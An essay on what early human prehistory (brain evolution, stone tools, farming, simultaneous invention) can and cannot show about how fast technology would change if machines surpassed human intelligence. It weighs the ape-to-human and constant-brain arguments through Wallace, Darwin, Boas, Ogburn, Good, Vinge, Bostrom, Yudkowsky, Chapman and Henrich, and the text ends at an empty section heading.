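# What the minds of early humans can tell us about the pace of technological change

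## What is being compared, and what would the comparison have to show?

Archaeologists, anthropologists and geneticists study the minds of early humans through the bones, stone tools, beads and traces of DNA they left behind. Forecasters also use their findings to debate how fast technology would change if people built machines more intelligent than themselves. This has never happened, so many forecasters treat human prehistory as the closest comparison.

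Two arguments about early humans and technological change rest on the same short list of dates. The ape-to-human argument is that a modest gain in ability separated people from chimpanzees and led to humans remaking the planet, so a further gain, in machines, would also have huge results. The constant-brain argument is that people had brains like ours for 200,000 years or more while their technology barely changed, and then technology advanced rapidly with little change in the brain, so intelligence cannot be what sets the pace.

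### The dates

Chimpanzees and bonobos are the closest living relatives of humans. Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, dated the split between the human and chimpanzee lineages to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. The date is less firm than this narrow range suggests. *Current Progress in Evolutionary Comparative Genomics of Great Apes* lists other estimates: 5 to 7 million years from earlier molecular work, 6 to 7 million from fossils, at least 7 to 8 million from work led by Langergraber, and 10.6 million from a calculation using non-human mutation rates. Anthropologists call any member of the human lineage since the split a hominin.

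The oldest known stone tools, from Lomekwi 3 in Kenya, are 3.3 million years old, 700,000 years older than the previous oldest, from Ethiopia (Harmand et al., 2015, *3.3-million-year-old stone tools from Lomekwi 3, West Turkana, Kenya*). According to Science News' *Earliest known stone tools unearthed in Kenya*, our genus, *Homo*, began only about 2.8 million years ago, and the site has yielded no hominin bones, so it is unclear who made the tools. Harmand suspects that even cruder tools remain undiscovered, perhaps from 4 million years ago or earlier.

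The earliest fossils attributed to our species, *Homo sapiens*, come from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco and are about 300,000 years old. They pushed the origin of the species back by 100,000 years, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *The first of our kind* (2017). The new date may also be revised. Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues (2017) wrote in *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco* that it was unclear whether the modern form appeared quickly around 200,000 years ago or developed gradually over the past 400,000 years. John Hawks, a paleoanthropologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, pointed out in Scientific American that Hublin's team had not compared the bones with those of *Homo antecessor*, a much older species from Spain, and he doubted that the Jebel Irhoud bones had to be *Homo sapiens*. Writers therefore give starting dates between 300,000 and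 200,000 years ago for "anatomically modern humans", people whose skeletons fall within or near the range of living humans.

Ornaments came much later. *Paleolithic eyed needles and the evolution of dress* dates the earliest known shell beads to about 142,000 years ago, at Bizmoune Cave in Morocco and other sites in northwest Africa. *Aterian shell beads from the coastal site of El Mnasra Cave* also identifies the Bizmoune beads as the oldest.

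In *Becoming Human*, the archaeologist Colin Renfrew (2006) dates the first settled villages in western Asia to around 11,000 years ago, with crops and herds soon after. By then the ice ages of the Pleistocene had given way to the warmer and steadier Holocene. He dates the first cities in Mesopotamia to not long after 4000 BC, with writing following them. People in China, Central America and West Africa took up farming separately, so a single date for farming refers to its earliest known start. Industry arose in the last couple of centuries, when, according to *Agentic processes in cultural evolution*, human influence on the Earth's chemistry and climate rose steeply.

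| Event | Approximate date | Share of the last 300,000 years since then |
|---|---|---|
| Split from the chimpanzee lineage | 5.5–6.3 million years ago | (earlier) |
| First known stone tools | 3.3 million years ago | (earlier) |
| First *Homo sapiens* fossils | 300,000 years ago | 100% |
| First known ornaments | 142,000 years ago | 47% |
| Farming | 11,000 years ago | 4% |
| Writing | 5,000–6,000 years ago | 2% |
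| Industry | a little over 200 years ago | 0.1% |

If *Homo sapiens* is 300,000 years old, farming covers about the last 4 percent of its history and industry about the last 0.1 percent. At 25 years per generation, about 12,000 generations have lived, about 440 of them since the first farmers and about nine since the first factories. Starting 200,000 years ago instead raises farming's share to 5.5 percent and leaves industry's at about 0.1 percent, so the dispute over Jebel Irhoud barely affects the proportions. If we count from the split from the chimpanzee lineage, *Homo sapiens* has existed for only the last 5 percent of the time, and nearly half of the time passed before the oldest known stone tool was made.

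### The two arguments, premise by premise

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the ape-to-human argument in a TED talk, transcribed on the subtitling site Amara. He compared Kanzi, a bonobo who had mastered 200 word-like symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. He said their brains were basically the same, though Witten's was a little larger and perhaps had a few tricks in its wiring. He argued that the changes must have been relatively minor, because complicated mechanisms take a long time to evolve and only 250,000 generations separate living humans from the ancestor they share with Kanzi (six million years, at 24 years per generation). Yet those changes led "from broken-off tree branches to intercontinental ballistic missiles". In an earlier draft of Amara's transcript, his next line attributes pretty much everything people have achieved to them. In a passage quoted by the Centre for the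 Study of Existential Risk, he described a future in which researchers work for many years to build a machine as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and for more years to match a dim human, and machines then surpass Witten within moments.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The brains of humans and chimpanzees differ only modestly, since evolution had about six million years in which to change them.
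2. What the two species have done with those brains differs enormously.
3. The modest difference in ability produced the enormous difference in results.
4. Machines could exceed humans in ability by at least as much as humans exceed chimpanzees.
5. Therefore such machines would also have enormous results.

The word "modest" shifts between describing a change in biology and describing a change in ability. Bostrom's evidence concerns biology, namely brain size, wiring and time to evolve. A small change in wiring might still make a large difference in ability, just as one missing part can stop an engine. If so, the lesson is that small biological changes can produce large gains in ability. This differs from the claim that small gains in ability have large results, and a forecaster could accept either claim without the other.

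Renfrew supplies most of the material for the constant-brain argument, although his subject was archaeology and he was not forecasting machines. A child born today, he wrote, would differ very little in innate capacities from one born 60,000 years ago, and so genetic change does not explain cities, writing or warfare. Renfrew (2013), in *Archaeological Evidence for Mind*, calls the long delay before such things appeared the sapient paradox. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor bring the same thought to artificial intelligence in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. Ancestral and modern humans, they write, differ little in biology, and the relevant differences lie in knowledge, tools and technology. In steps:

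1. People's innate capacity has stayed about the same for 200,000 years or more.
2. Technology stood nearly still for most of that time, then changed fast in the last 10,000 years or so and faster again in the last two centuries.
3. Something that stayed the same cannot explain why the pace changed.
4. So something other than innate capacity made the pace change.
5. Therefore intelligence is not what sets the pace, and more intelligent machines would not, for that reason alone, speed technology up.

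Researchers dispute the claim that cognitive capacity did not change. *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, for instance, reports that brain size was within today's range by 300,000 years ago, but that brain shape reached today's range only between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* dates variants associated with intelligence to comparatively recent times.

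Even if mental capacity stayed the same while technology sped up, that would show only that a change in capacity did not cause the speedup. A rise in capacity could still speed technology up further. Similarly, two harvests from the same field can differ because of the rain, even though richer soil would have improved both.

### Different baselines, opposite directions

The ape-to-human argument and the constant-brain argument lead to opposite forecasts because they make different comparisons. The first compares people with another species, which differs from them in both ability and results. The second compares people with their own ancestors, who supposedly had the same ability but got different results.

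The premises conflict much less than the conclusions do. If innate capacity has been constant, the gap in capacity between a chimpanzee and a human of 100,000 years ago was as wide as the gap between a chimpanzee and an engineer now. But the human of that time had neither farms nor missiles. *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* describes people through most of their 300,000 years as "rather ordinary, even rare, organisms". So the gap in capacity was not enough by itself to produce what Bostrom points to, and something else had to build up first. But chimpanzees have had just as long since the two lineages split, and nothing has built up among them on a similar scale. One could reasonably hold that human capacity was necessary for everything that followed and that some other factor determined the timing. That view draws on both arguments but supports neither forecast as it stands.

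### Innate capacity and realised ability

In this debate, "intelligence" can mean innate capacity or realised ability. Innate capacity is what a person could learn to do, given their biology and any upbringing. Realised ability is what a person can actually do, given their biology, upbringing, tools and inherited knowledge.

Suppose a newborn girl from 50,000 years ago could grow up in a present-day city while her twin stayed behind. If Renfrew is right about innate capacities, the girl in the city learns to read, finds fractions about as hard as her classmates do, and may end up designing bridges. Her twin never sees a written word but can probably make a stone blade and follow an animal's tracks, which the girl in the city cannot. The twins would have the same innate capacity but very different realised abilities. Nobody can run this experiment, so claims about the capacities of early people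 rest on indirect evidence. A capacity can also go unused and unnoticed for a very long time, since nobody living 50,000 years ago could have found out that children can learn to read when there was nothing to read.

The ape-to-human argument is about innate capacity, since no amount of schooling would have made Kanzi as capable as Witten. In the constant-brain argument, innate capacity stays fixed while realised ability rises greatly. Narayanan and Kapoor mean realised ability when they call modern humans "superintelligent" compared with people before technology. The claim that human intelligence has hardly changed can therefore be true of innate capacity but very wrong about realised ability, so two people can disagree about it while agreeing on the facts.

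Some researchers distrust the word "innate" altogether. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* argues that the concept is not useful for recent human cognition, in part because people seem to have evolved general-purpose improvements, such as finer motor skill and a longer childhood, rather than special-purpose mental modules. *Becoming human in the age of AI* makes a related objection to the phrase "Stone Age brain", because it suggests a brain fixed for hunting and gathering, whereas humans stand out for how far they adapt. Defining capacity by what a person could learn avoids much of this dispute, because it leaves open how the learning works.

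### Four things to establish

Anyone who reasons from early minds to future machines, in either direction, has to establish four things:

1. Ability differed between the two cases (or, for the constant-brain argument, did not).
2. The rate of technological change differed.
3. The difference in ability caused the difference in rate (or, for the constant-brain argument, something else caused it).
4. The same cause would act in the future case.

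Narayanan and Kapoor object that intelligence is not well defined for comparisons across species, let alone measurable on a single scale. They prefer to discuss power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. This is a fair objection to any chart that puts mice, chimpanzees and physicists along one line. But power is very close to the change we want to explain. If we measure ability by how much a creature changes its surroundings, then "more ability brings more change" is true by definition, and no evidence from prehistory could count against it. Ability therefore has to be measured by something other than technology.

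The rate of technological change is easy to confuse with the level of technology. The level is the stock of techniques people have at a given date, and the rate is how fast that stock grows. Tree branches and missiles represent different levels, and comparing them doesn't show when the growth happened or how steady it was.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a stock of techniques doubles every 20,000 years. Over 300,000 years it doubles 15 times and ends about 33,000 times as large as it began, with half of the final stock appearing in the last 20,000 years. Someone looking back would see little change for most of the period and rapid change near the end. In symbols, d*L*/d*t* = *kL*, where *L* is the size of the stock and *k* is its proportional rate of growth. The yearly gain keeps rising even though *k* is constant. To show that the pace changed, a defender of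 the constant-brain argument needs evidence that *k* rose. And if *k* depends partly on ability, more able minds would raise it, even if ability had been constant until then.

The ape-to-human argument has the least evidence about cause, because it rests on one pair of species that differ in many ways at once. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, puts symbolic language first in his list of differences. Anyone who attributes the whole outcome to general intelligence has to explain why language, hands, or a long childhood were not a large part of the cause.

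Vinding's main objection is to applying the comparison to future machines. He calls the difference in understanding and technology between humans and chimpanzees, in an important sense, a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated. If hominins went from lacking something to having it, a machine with more of it would not be repeating that step. Bostrom compares machines passing the human level to a train running through a station, which assumes that the same scale simply continues beyond humans.

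The constant-brain argument has its own problem when used to forecast the future, one that its defenders rarely address. The argument assumes that innate capacity never rose during the period it draws on, so its evidence includes no example of the rise in capacity that the forecast is about.

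## Who has argued from early minds, and to what end?

Renfrew and Bostrom joined a debate that was well over a century old. In 1869 the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, pointed out that people without farms or writing had brains nearly as large as those of Europeans. He thought this showed that natural selection could not have produced the human mind; he was not trying to explain the pace of technology. Later writers drew quite different conclusions from much the same observation, that people's brains differ far less than their achievements.

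### Wallace's puzzle

Wallace first published the argument in the *Quarterly Review* and developed it a year later in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870). He had only a few prehistoric skulls, so he used living foragers as stand-ins for early people.

Wallace took average brain volumes from the skull collections of his day: 94 cubic inches (about 1,540 cubic centimetres) for Germanic peoples, 91 for the Inuit, 82 for Aboriginal Australians and Tasmanians, and 77 for the Bushmen of southern Africa. He warned that the lowest figures came from few specimens. An orangutan had 28 cubic inches and a gorilla about 30. He reckoned that if the average ape scored 10, foragers scored 26 and Europeans 32. The prehistoric skulls fitted the pattern, and one from a Stone Age lake village in Switzerland matched the skull of a Swiss youth of his own time.

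He then compared what people did with these brains. The best mathematics students at Cambridge could earn thirty times the marks of the weakest honours students. He thought even a thousand to one would understate the gap between a good mathematician and someone whose people counted only to three or five. Yet their brains might differ in size by no more than six to five. He also claimed that foragers' languages had no words for abstract ideas, and that their daily lives took little more thought than a wolf's or a fox's. On these premises, the large brain seemed "an instrument beyond the needs of its possessor". Anthropologists have since found that both claims about foragers are false.

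This was a problem for natural selection, which favours only what is useful at the time and cannot prepare a species for its future. A brain slightly larger than a gorilla's should have been enough. Wallace reasoned that when an organ is useless at first and indispensable later, we should suspect foresight, just as we would infer a breeder from a dairy cow. He saw similar signs of preparation in the hand, the singing voice and the hairless back, and concluded that a superior intelligence had guided human evolution.

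Wallace had noticed the gap between innate capacity and realised ability, and he already held a version of the constant-brain premise. In the 1869 article he wrote that foragers' brains could produce results equal to those of Europeans, on average, after two or three thousand years of gradual development. He was wrong to think that such a gap needs a planner. Kanzi learned symbols that no wild bonobo uses, so even an ape's brain can do things that its ordinary life never requires. Wallace also measured ability poorly. Examination marks depend heavily on training, so a thousandfold gap in marks is weak evidence of whether the untrained person could have learned the mathematics.

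Another objection was that elephants and whales have larger brains than people do. A reviewer raised it at the time, in an article that SciPer's *Review of Contributions to the Theory of Natural Selection* summarises.

### Darwin's reply

Before he had seen Wallace's article, Darwin, in *To A. R. Wallace 27 March [1869]*, hoped that Wallace had not "murdered too completely your own & my child", meaning natural selection. After reading it, he wrote to Wallace on 14 April 1869 that he would have thought someone else had added the remarks on humans. He said he differed "grievously" from Wallace and saw no need for any additional cause. The following January he was still complaining: "I groan over Man".

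Darwin replied in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that foragers did not have more brain than they needed. People in the "rudest state", he wrote, were already the most dominant animals that had ever lived, and had spread more widely than any other highly organised form of life. They had language, weapons, traps and canoes, and they used fire to make tough roots digestible and poisonous ones harmless. Even throwing a stone accurately or chipping a flint took great skill and practice. All this came from observation, memory, curiosity, imagination and reason, so a better brain would have helped its owner at every stage.

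The reply also suggests an answer to the question about mathematics, although Darwin did not spell it out. If foragers survived by general reasoning, people could later apply it to algebra, and natural selection need not have prepared anyone for algebra specifically.

Darwin had some evidence of his own about innate capacity. In the second edition of *The Descent of Man* (1874), he recalled three people from Tierra del Fuego who had lived for some years in England and then sailed with him on the *Beagle*. He was continually surprised at how closely they resembled Europeans in disposition and in most of their mental faculties. Their case is a weak version of the experiment with the twins, because there were only three Fuegians, they were Darwin's contemporaries, and he judged them from personal acquaintance. He still ranked their people among the "lowest barbarians", and he accepted the same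 kind of skull averages that Wallace had used.

In *From A. R. Wallace 27 January 1871*, Wallace told Darwin that the chapters on man were intensely interesting but had not yet convinced him on his own "special heresy".

### Boas separates achievement from capacity

Wallace and Darwin agreed that living peoples could be ranked by mental development, with foragers near the bottom. The anthropologist Franz Boas attacked this assumption in *The Mind of Primitive Man* (1911). Many of his contemporaries attributed Europe's technology to the supposed superiority of European minds, but Boas argued that achievement is a poor guide to capacity. He held that human mental capacity had varied very little over the last few thousand years, while societies had come to differ enormously. He concluded that the differences between societies had to come from each people's history and culture, not from differences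 in capacity.

The dates support this view. Suppose people in one region took up farming 4,000 years later than people in another. That delay is long compared with written history, but it is little more than 1 percent of the 300,000 years for which *Homo sapiens* may have existed. Local differences in climate, wild plants and contact with neighbours could easily explain it, without any difference in ability.

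Wallace and Boas started from nearly the same mismatch between brains and achievements, but Wallace inferred a guiding intelligence, while Boas inferred that achievements come from something other than brains. Boas's conclusion has lasted, but it applies less to early humans than it may seem to, because he was comparing societies within one living species. If some mental capacity had emerged 100,000 years ago and spread to the ancestors of everyone now alive, all living peoples would share it, and comparing them could not reveal that earlier humans had lacked it.

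### Ogburn and the growth of inventions

William Ogburn, a sociologist at Columbia University, accepted Boas's conclusion and applied it to change over time. As a young man he had drawn up a list of what he called the "great questions". One of them, according to the memorial essay *William Fielding Ogburn*, was how an animal with the original nature of a cave man adapts to life in the modern city. Ogburn (1922), in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature*, gave his fullest answer. He reasoned roughly as follows:

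1. Social life is changing very fast, while climate and geology change as slowly as they ever did.
2. Human biology changes through mutations, which are rare, and nothing suggests that it changes faster now than in the past. It has hardly changed since the last ice age.
3. Biological change therefore cannot explain the growth of culture since then.
4. Culture grows because people add new inventions to those they already have, while discarding some of the old ones.
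5. The more inventions people have, the more often they can make new ones, so the stock grows somewhat as money does at compound interest.
6. The accumulation of inventions therefore explains the growth of culture, and explains why the growth sped up.

The second step is weaker than Ogburn supposed. Natural selection can make an existing gene variant more or less common without a new mutation, so a population's biology can change even when mutations are rare.

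Ogburn's argument depends mostly on the fifth step, which, like the hypothetical stock that doubles every 20,000 years, requires no change in the people. He therefore had an explanation for the long, slow early period decades before Renfrew called it a paradox. Growth could even outpace compound interest if inventors work mainly by combining things. Ten techniques can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so a stock ten times as large offers 110 times as many pairs to try. Most pairs are useless, however, and someone has to notice the useful ones.

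Ogburn thought culture changed in jumps, with quieter periods between them, and he listed obstacles such as the difficulty of inventing, the slow spread of new ideas and the resistance of people with vested interests. These qualifications make his account more realistic but also harder to test. If the number of existing inventions alone set the pace, a society with more of them would always change faster than one with fewer. But if vested interests and slow diffusion can also hold a society back, the theory is consistent with almost any record of uneven change.

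### The list of simultaneous inventions

Ogburn had independent evidence for one part of the argument. If inventions depend mainly on what people already know, different people should often make the same invention at about the same time, without copying each other. Ogburn and his fellow sociologist Dorothy Thomas collected 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable* (1922). They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor.

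*Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* traces the idea back at least to a 1917 paper by the anthropologist A. L. Kroeber, and reports that sociologists came to treat it as firmly established after Ogburn and Thomas published their list. It adds that, besides the knowledge and tools, there must be a fair number of investigators who have turned their attention to the problem. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), Kelly describes a later analysis of the same list by the psychologist Dean Simonton, who found the inventors to be nearly interchangeable.

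"Inevitable" is still too strong a word for what the list can show. If ten people work on the same problem and each has an independent 20 percent chance of solving it within a decade, the chance that nobody solves it is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent. The chance that exactly one person does is about 27 percent, which leaves about 62 percent for two or more. Simultaneous invention would be the usual outcome, even though about one problem in nine would go unsolved. A list of only multiple inventions leaves out the problems that nobody solved and the inventions that only one person made.

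The list has limited bearing on the constant-brain argument. It is good evidence that technology rarely depends on a single exceptional person, so an early society did not continue to have few tools merely because it lacked one genius. But every inventor on the list was human, so it cannot be used to predict what would happen if inventors were much more or much less capable than people. Chimpanzees have lived alongside people who use fire and iron and have adopted neither, so access to the preconditions is not enough without the capacity to use them.

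Ogburn himself was concerned with the strain on people. In the last part of his book, he asks whether culture has changed so quickly that it now conflicts with an unchanging human biology, a question the psychologist Floyd Allport noted in a 1924 review also titled *Social Change*. Alvin Toffler brought a similar worry to a much larger audience in *Future Shock* (1970).

### The turn to machines

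Wallace and Darwin disagreed about where the human mind came from, and Boas and Ogburn were explaining differences that already existed. None of these writers was predicting what a more intelligent being would do, so they did not need to assume, as forecasters of machine intelligence must, that the same causes would act beyond the human range of intelligence.

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect rapid change that did not rely on prehistory. In the passage that Vernor Vinge later quoted, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people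 would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one before the end of the twentieth century.

Good's argument has the same feedback structure as Ogburn's, in which inventions make further inventions easier. But Ogburn held the inventors' ability fixed, while Good's inventions include better inventors, so ability compounds too. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. If each new machine could do twice as much work as the last but took ten times as much work to improve, progress would slow down. We can't determine how quickly the difficulty rises from Good's definition or from the fossil record.

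In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, predicted a change "comparable to the rise of human life on Earth". He called it a singularity because he thought existing models of the future would fail beyond it, and he said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge's comparison rests on how quickly different processes try things out. Animals adapt and even invent, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection allows. Natural selection tests a variation by letting animals live or die with it, so the world acts as its own simulator, and each test takes at least a generation. People can simulate a plan in their heads by asking "what if?" and discard a bad one without acting on it. Vinge thought this let them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that machines running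 such simulations even faster would take us into a regime as different from the human past as people are from other animals.

Darwin's example of the poisonous root illustrates Vinge's point. A population that eats the root might evolve some tolerance for it over many generations and many deaths. A person who has seen cooking soften other foods can guess that fire might help and try it the same evening.

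This is a better argument than a simple comparison between brains and missiles because it explains how ability produces change, but the dates are a problem for it. If thinking ahead is thousands of times faster than natural selection, and people 200,000 years ago could think ahead, then tools should have started to improve quickly long before they did. One explanation is that mental simulation is limited by what the thinker already knows. Someone who has never seen molten metal can't work out in their head how to cast a bronze axe. On this view, early humans could think quickly but knew too little, and Ogburn's stock of inventions had to build up first. A machine trained on that stock would start with most of it, which a defender of Vinge could reasonably count in his favour.

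Vinge recognized that a faster mind is not necessarily a better one. He doubted that a dog's mind, run very fast, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living". He therefore distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. His argument about simulation speed supports the weak form most directly. For the strong form and the months after its arrival, he admitted that he had "only analogies to point to", namely the rise of humankind.

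He also allowed for another route, writing that whenever people find better ways to get and share information, they have in some sense already raised their intelligence. This treats a person with a computer as more intelligent than the same person without one, so part of his forecast is about what people can do with their tools and could come true without any change in innate capacity.

Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky later made the comparison with apes central to the case that machine intelligence could be dangerous. Others used early minds to argue for improving human ones. *A Second Human Singularity*, a post on the Practical Ethics blog, starts from a claim by several contributors to a Royal Society volume that human brains have been biologically stable for the last 60,000 to 70,000 years. On their account, people then became far better at teaching and learning because they recognized that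 other creatures have minds, and knowledge accumulated. The post likens this to a singularity and suggests that drugs that improve memory or concentration might set off another. But if a social insight started the first one after brains had stopped changing, the example supports better teaching at least as well as better drugs.

### Chapman's objection

David Chapman, a writer with a background in artificial intelligence research, used the same history against the forecasters in his web-book *Better without AI* (2023). He complained that writers on AI risk assume superintelligence would bring vast powers, and rarely examine which powers or how. One reason they give is that people are more powerful than chimpanzees because they are more intelligent. Chapman replied that for hundreds of thousands of years humans were not more powerful than chimpanzees. Technologies that gave people much power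 began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution, and the gains since the Industrial Revolution almost certainly did not come from a rise in innate intelligence. François Chollet, an AI researcher, has likewise argued that much of human intelligence lies in accumulated culture.

Darwin considered people without advanced technology the most dominant animal that had ever appeared, while Chapman considers them no more powerful than chimpanzees. They are partly talking about different periods, since Darwin was describing foragers of his own century, who had inherited many thousands of years of inventions. They also differ about what power means. Chapman has a strong case if it means reshaping whole landscapes or supporting dense populations. But if it means the ability to live in many different places, foragers had far surpassed chimpanzees well before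 anyone farmed. They had reached the Arctic and Australia, while chimpanzees stayed in tropical Africa. Chapman's "few thousand years" is therefore too short for some kinds of power, even if it is about right for others.

Chapman's objection does not need the stronger version of the claim. If humans can have high innate capacity but little power for even 100,000 years, then a forecaster cannot assume that a more intelligent machine would be more powerful, and has to say what else it would need. Chapman calls the role of intelligence in science and technology mostly unknown, and he stops short of the full constant-brain argument, which concludes that intelligence has little effect on the pace of technology.

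## Does the step from apes to humans show that a small gain in ability changes everything?

Chapman's objection is strongest against forecasters who go straight from apes to missiles. It mostly doesn't apply to the version of the ape-to-human argument made by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he grants that all known technological progress came from essentially the same brain design, and he looks for evidence in the earlier period when hominin brains were still growing. He asks whether improvements to the mind became harder to find, or less valuable, as minds got better. If they did, a machine slightly more able than people might soon stop improving.

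### What growing brains can show

By Yudkowsky's figures, a human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, has six times as much prefrontal cortex (a region involved in planning), and uses about 20 percent of the body's energy. He is almost certain that most of the difference in ability comes from how the brain is organised, which he calls its algorithms, rather than its size. He reasons that an organ's size can change quickly under strong selection, so if scaling up the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early small-brained hominin, had been enough to make a human, humans should have evolved much sooner.

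His inference from brain growth runs as follows:

1. Brain tissue is expensive, and the body could spend the same energy on its immune system. Natural selection tends towards a balance in which a little more energy brings about the same gain in offspring wherever the body spends it.
2. Suppose a mutation improves the brain's organisation, so that it does the same thinking on 19 percent of the body's energy instead of 20.
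3. If extra thinking brought few extra offspring, or extra tissue added little thinking, the brain should then shrink. Someone whose rooms are already bright enough will respond to more efficient bulbs by spending less on lighting.
4. Hominin brains grew.
5. So better organisation must have made additional brain tissue more worth having, and additional thinking must still have paid for itself in offspring.

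Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. For example, when lighting becomes cheaper to run, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total. In *New report*, the post announcing the paper, Yudkowsky stressed that brain growth is evidence about these returns, not a direct measure of how intelligence increases with brain size.

He also argues from timing. In his round figures, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus* from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from *Homo sapiens*. If each improvement had been ten times harder than the last, the later interval should have been much longer than the earlier one. He acknowledges that these names need not mark equal steps in ability. He thinks that selection on brains probably intensified, so the later steps may have taken more selection than the dates suggest.

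His answer relies on a result from population genetics. If a new mutation raises its carriers' expected number of offspring by a fraction *s*, it has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to everyone, and the spread takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations in a population of *N*. With a population of 100,000 and an advantage of 3 percent, the chance is 6 percent and the spread takes 768 generations, or about 19,000 years. With an advantage of 0.3 percent, the chance falls to 0.6 percent and the spread takes about 190,000 years. If later improvements to the brain had each brought only a tiny benefit, nearly all of them would have died out by chance. Hominin minds did improve, so the benefit of each improvement can't have fallen very far.

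This is a good argument about offspring but a much weaker one about technology. Someone slightly better at judging a rival's intentions might raise more children without improving any tools. Yudkowsky allows for a related case in which everyone wants to mate with whoever seems cleverest. A small gain in ability could then bring a large reproductive reward that has no equivalent for a machine working on a scientific problem. People of great ability may also have few children. The mathematician John von Neumann, Yudkowsky's example of extreme human ability, had only one.

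The argument also depends on brains becoming better organised as they grew. Vijay Balasubramanian, a physicist quoted in Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, thinks that just adding brain cells very likely brings diminishing returns. The argument and his view could both be right, but then the fossils would be poor evidence for what happens when someone enlarges a mind without redesigning it.

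### The Neanderthal caveat

Yudkowsky notes that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people, and concludes that there has been no strong selection for larger brains as such in very recent evolutionary history. Difficult childbirth might explain why heads stopped getting larger, but he doubts that it is the whole reason, because some people have larger heads than average and their mothers survived. In a footnote he calls it plausible that the benefits of extra cognition had levelled off so much that later gains in efficiency reduced the resources brains needed instead of making brains larger.

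This concession matters more than its place in a footnote suggests. Forecasters want to know what happens just above the human level, and the last few hundred thousand years are the nearest evidence. We can't tell from brain size alone why brains stopped growing. Perhaps thinking better did not help foragers have more children, which would not hold back a machine. Or perhaps a larger brain of the human design does not think much better, which would be more discouraging.

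Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares use a different example in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that groups of people, such as the Spanish conquistadors, have repeatedly used fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning to dominate others, even though the two sides' brains did not differ significantly in size or design. They add that small advantages can compound very quickly.

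The example of the conquistadors avoids the problem of comparing two species. But their advantage was in realised ability, since they had ships, steel and horses. Smallpox and large numbers of local allies also helped them. A defender of the constant-brain argument could use the same example, because it shows people with equal brains getting very unequal results.

### Did humans barely qualify?

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that humans are probably close to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation. He thought we filled that role because we got there first, not because we are especially well suited to it. If he is right, minds far more intelligent than ours are possible.

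The reasoning is like guessing the height of a child on a fairground ride that has a minimum height. If she went on the ride as soon as she was tall enough, she must be close to the minimum, but if she waited three years, she may be well above it, unless she had stopped growing.

If the earliest humans had enough ability to start a civilisation, they seem to have taken a long time to do so. Bostrom's claim could still be true if ability rose little during that time, as Renfrew believed, or if people reached the necessary level only shortly before they began to farm. The claim fails if they reached that level early and then kept improving.

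Early humans had time to improve. If a mutation with a 3 percent advantage took 768 generations to spread, about 15 could have spread one after another in 300,000 years, and more could have spread side by side. People in several parts of the world also took up farming separately, so many populations must have had enough ability by then. This makes it less likely that they had all only just reached the threshold.

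The threshold probably depends on circumstances. Living by farming might take more ability in a harsh, unsteady climate than in a mild one, so "least intelligent" has no single meaning unless we specify a place and time. Even if humans only just passed the threshold, that doesn't show what greater ability would bring.

### Brains and culture driving each other

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2016), Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, gives another account of the difference between humans and other apes. He thinks people became unusually good at learning from each other, so techniques could improve over many lifetimes without anyone fully understanding why they worked. These techniques then changed the course of human evolution.

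A reply to *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises how this worked with food. Once people could process food before eating it, they could manage with smaller stomachs and support larger brains. Larger brains could hold more culture, which made large brains even more useful. Henrich's evidence includes European explorers who died because they lacked the knowledge that let foragers live well in the same places, and isolated populations that lost techniques. He also points out that chimpanzees do better than people on some tests of working memory and in some games where a player has to be unpredictable.

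Henrich's account explains Yudkowsky's evidence differently. Yudkowsky infers that something made extra brain tissue more valuable, and he credits better organisation. A growing stock of techniques would have had the same effect, since a larger memory is more useful when there is more to remember. If much of the benefit came from these techniques, a more capable mind working alone would gain less than the growth of hominin brains suggests.

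Mark Changizi, an evolutionary neurobiologist, takes the cultural explanation further. He argues that language, writing and music evolved culturally into forms that an ape's brain could process, and that they make people seem much more different from other apes than they are biologically.

Yudkowsky answers this in his paper through an imagined critic, who says that chimpanzees fitted with implants that passed skills directly from one brain to another would probably still not understand linear algebra in a million years. If so, knowledge can accumulate only among minds that are able to use it. Henrich would not deny this, because learning from others is itself an innate capacity, and chimpanzees have much less of it. His account therefore supports the idea that a small biological change can eventually have enormous results, but it also implies that those results may take thousands of generations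 to appear.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

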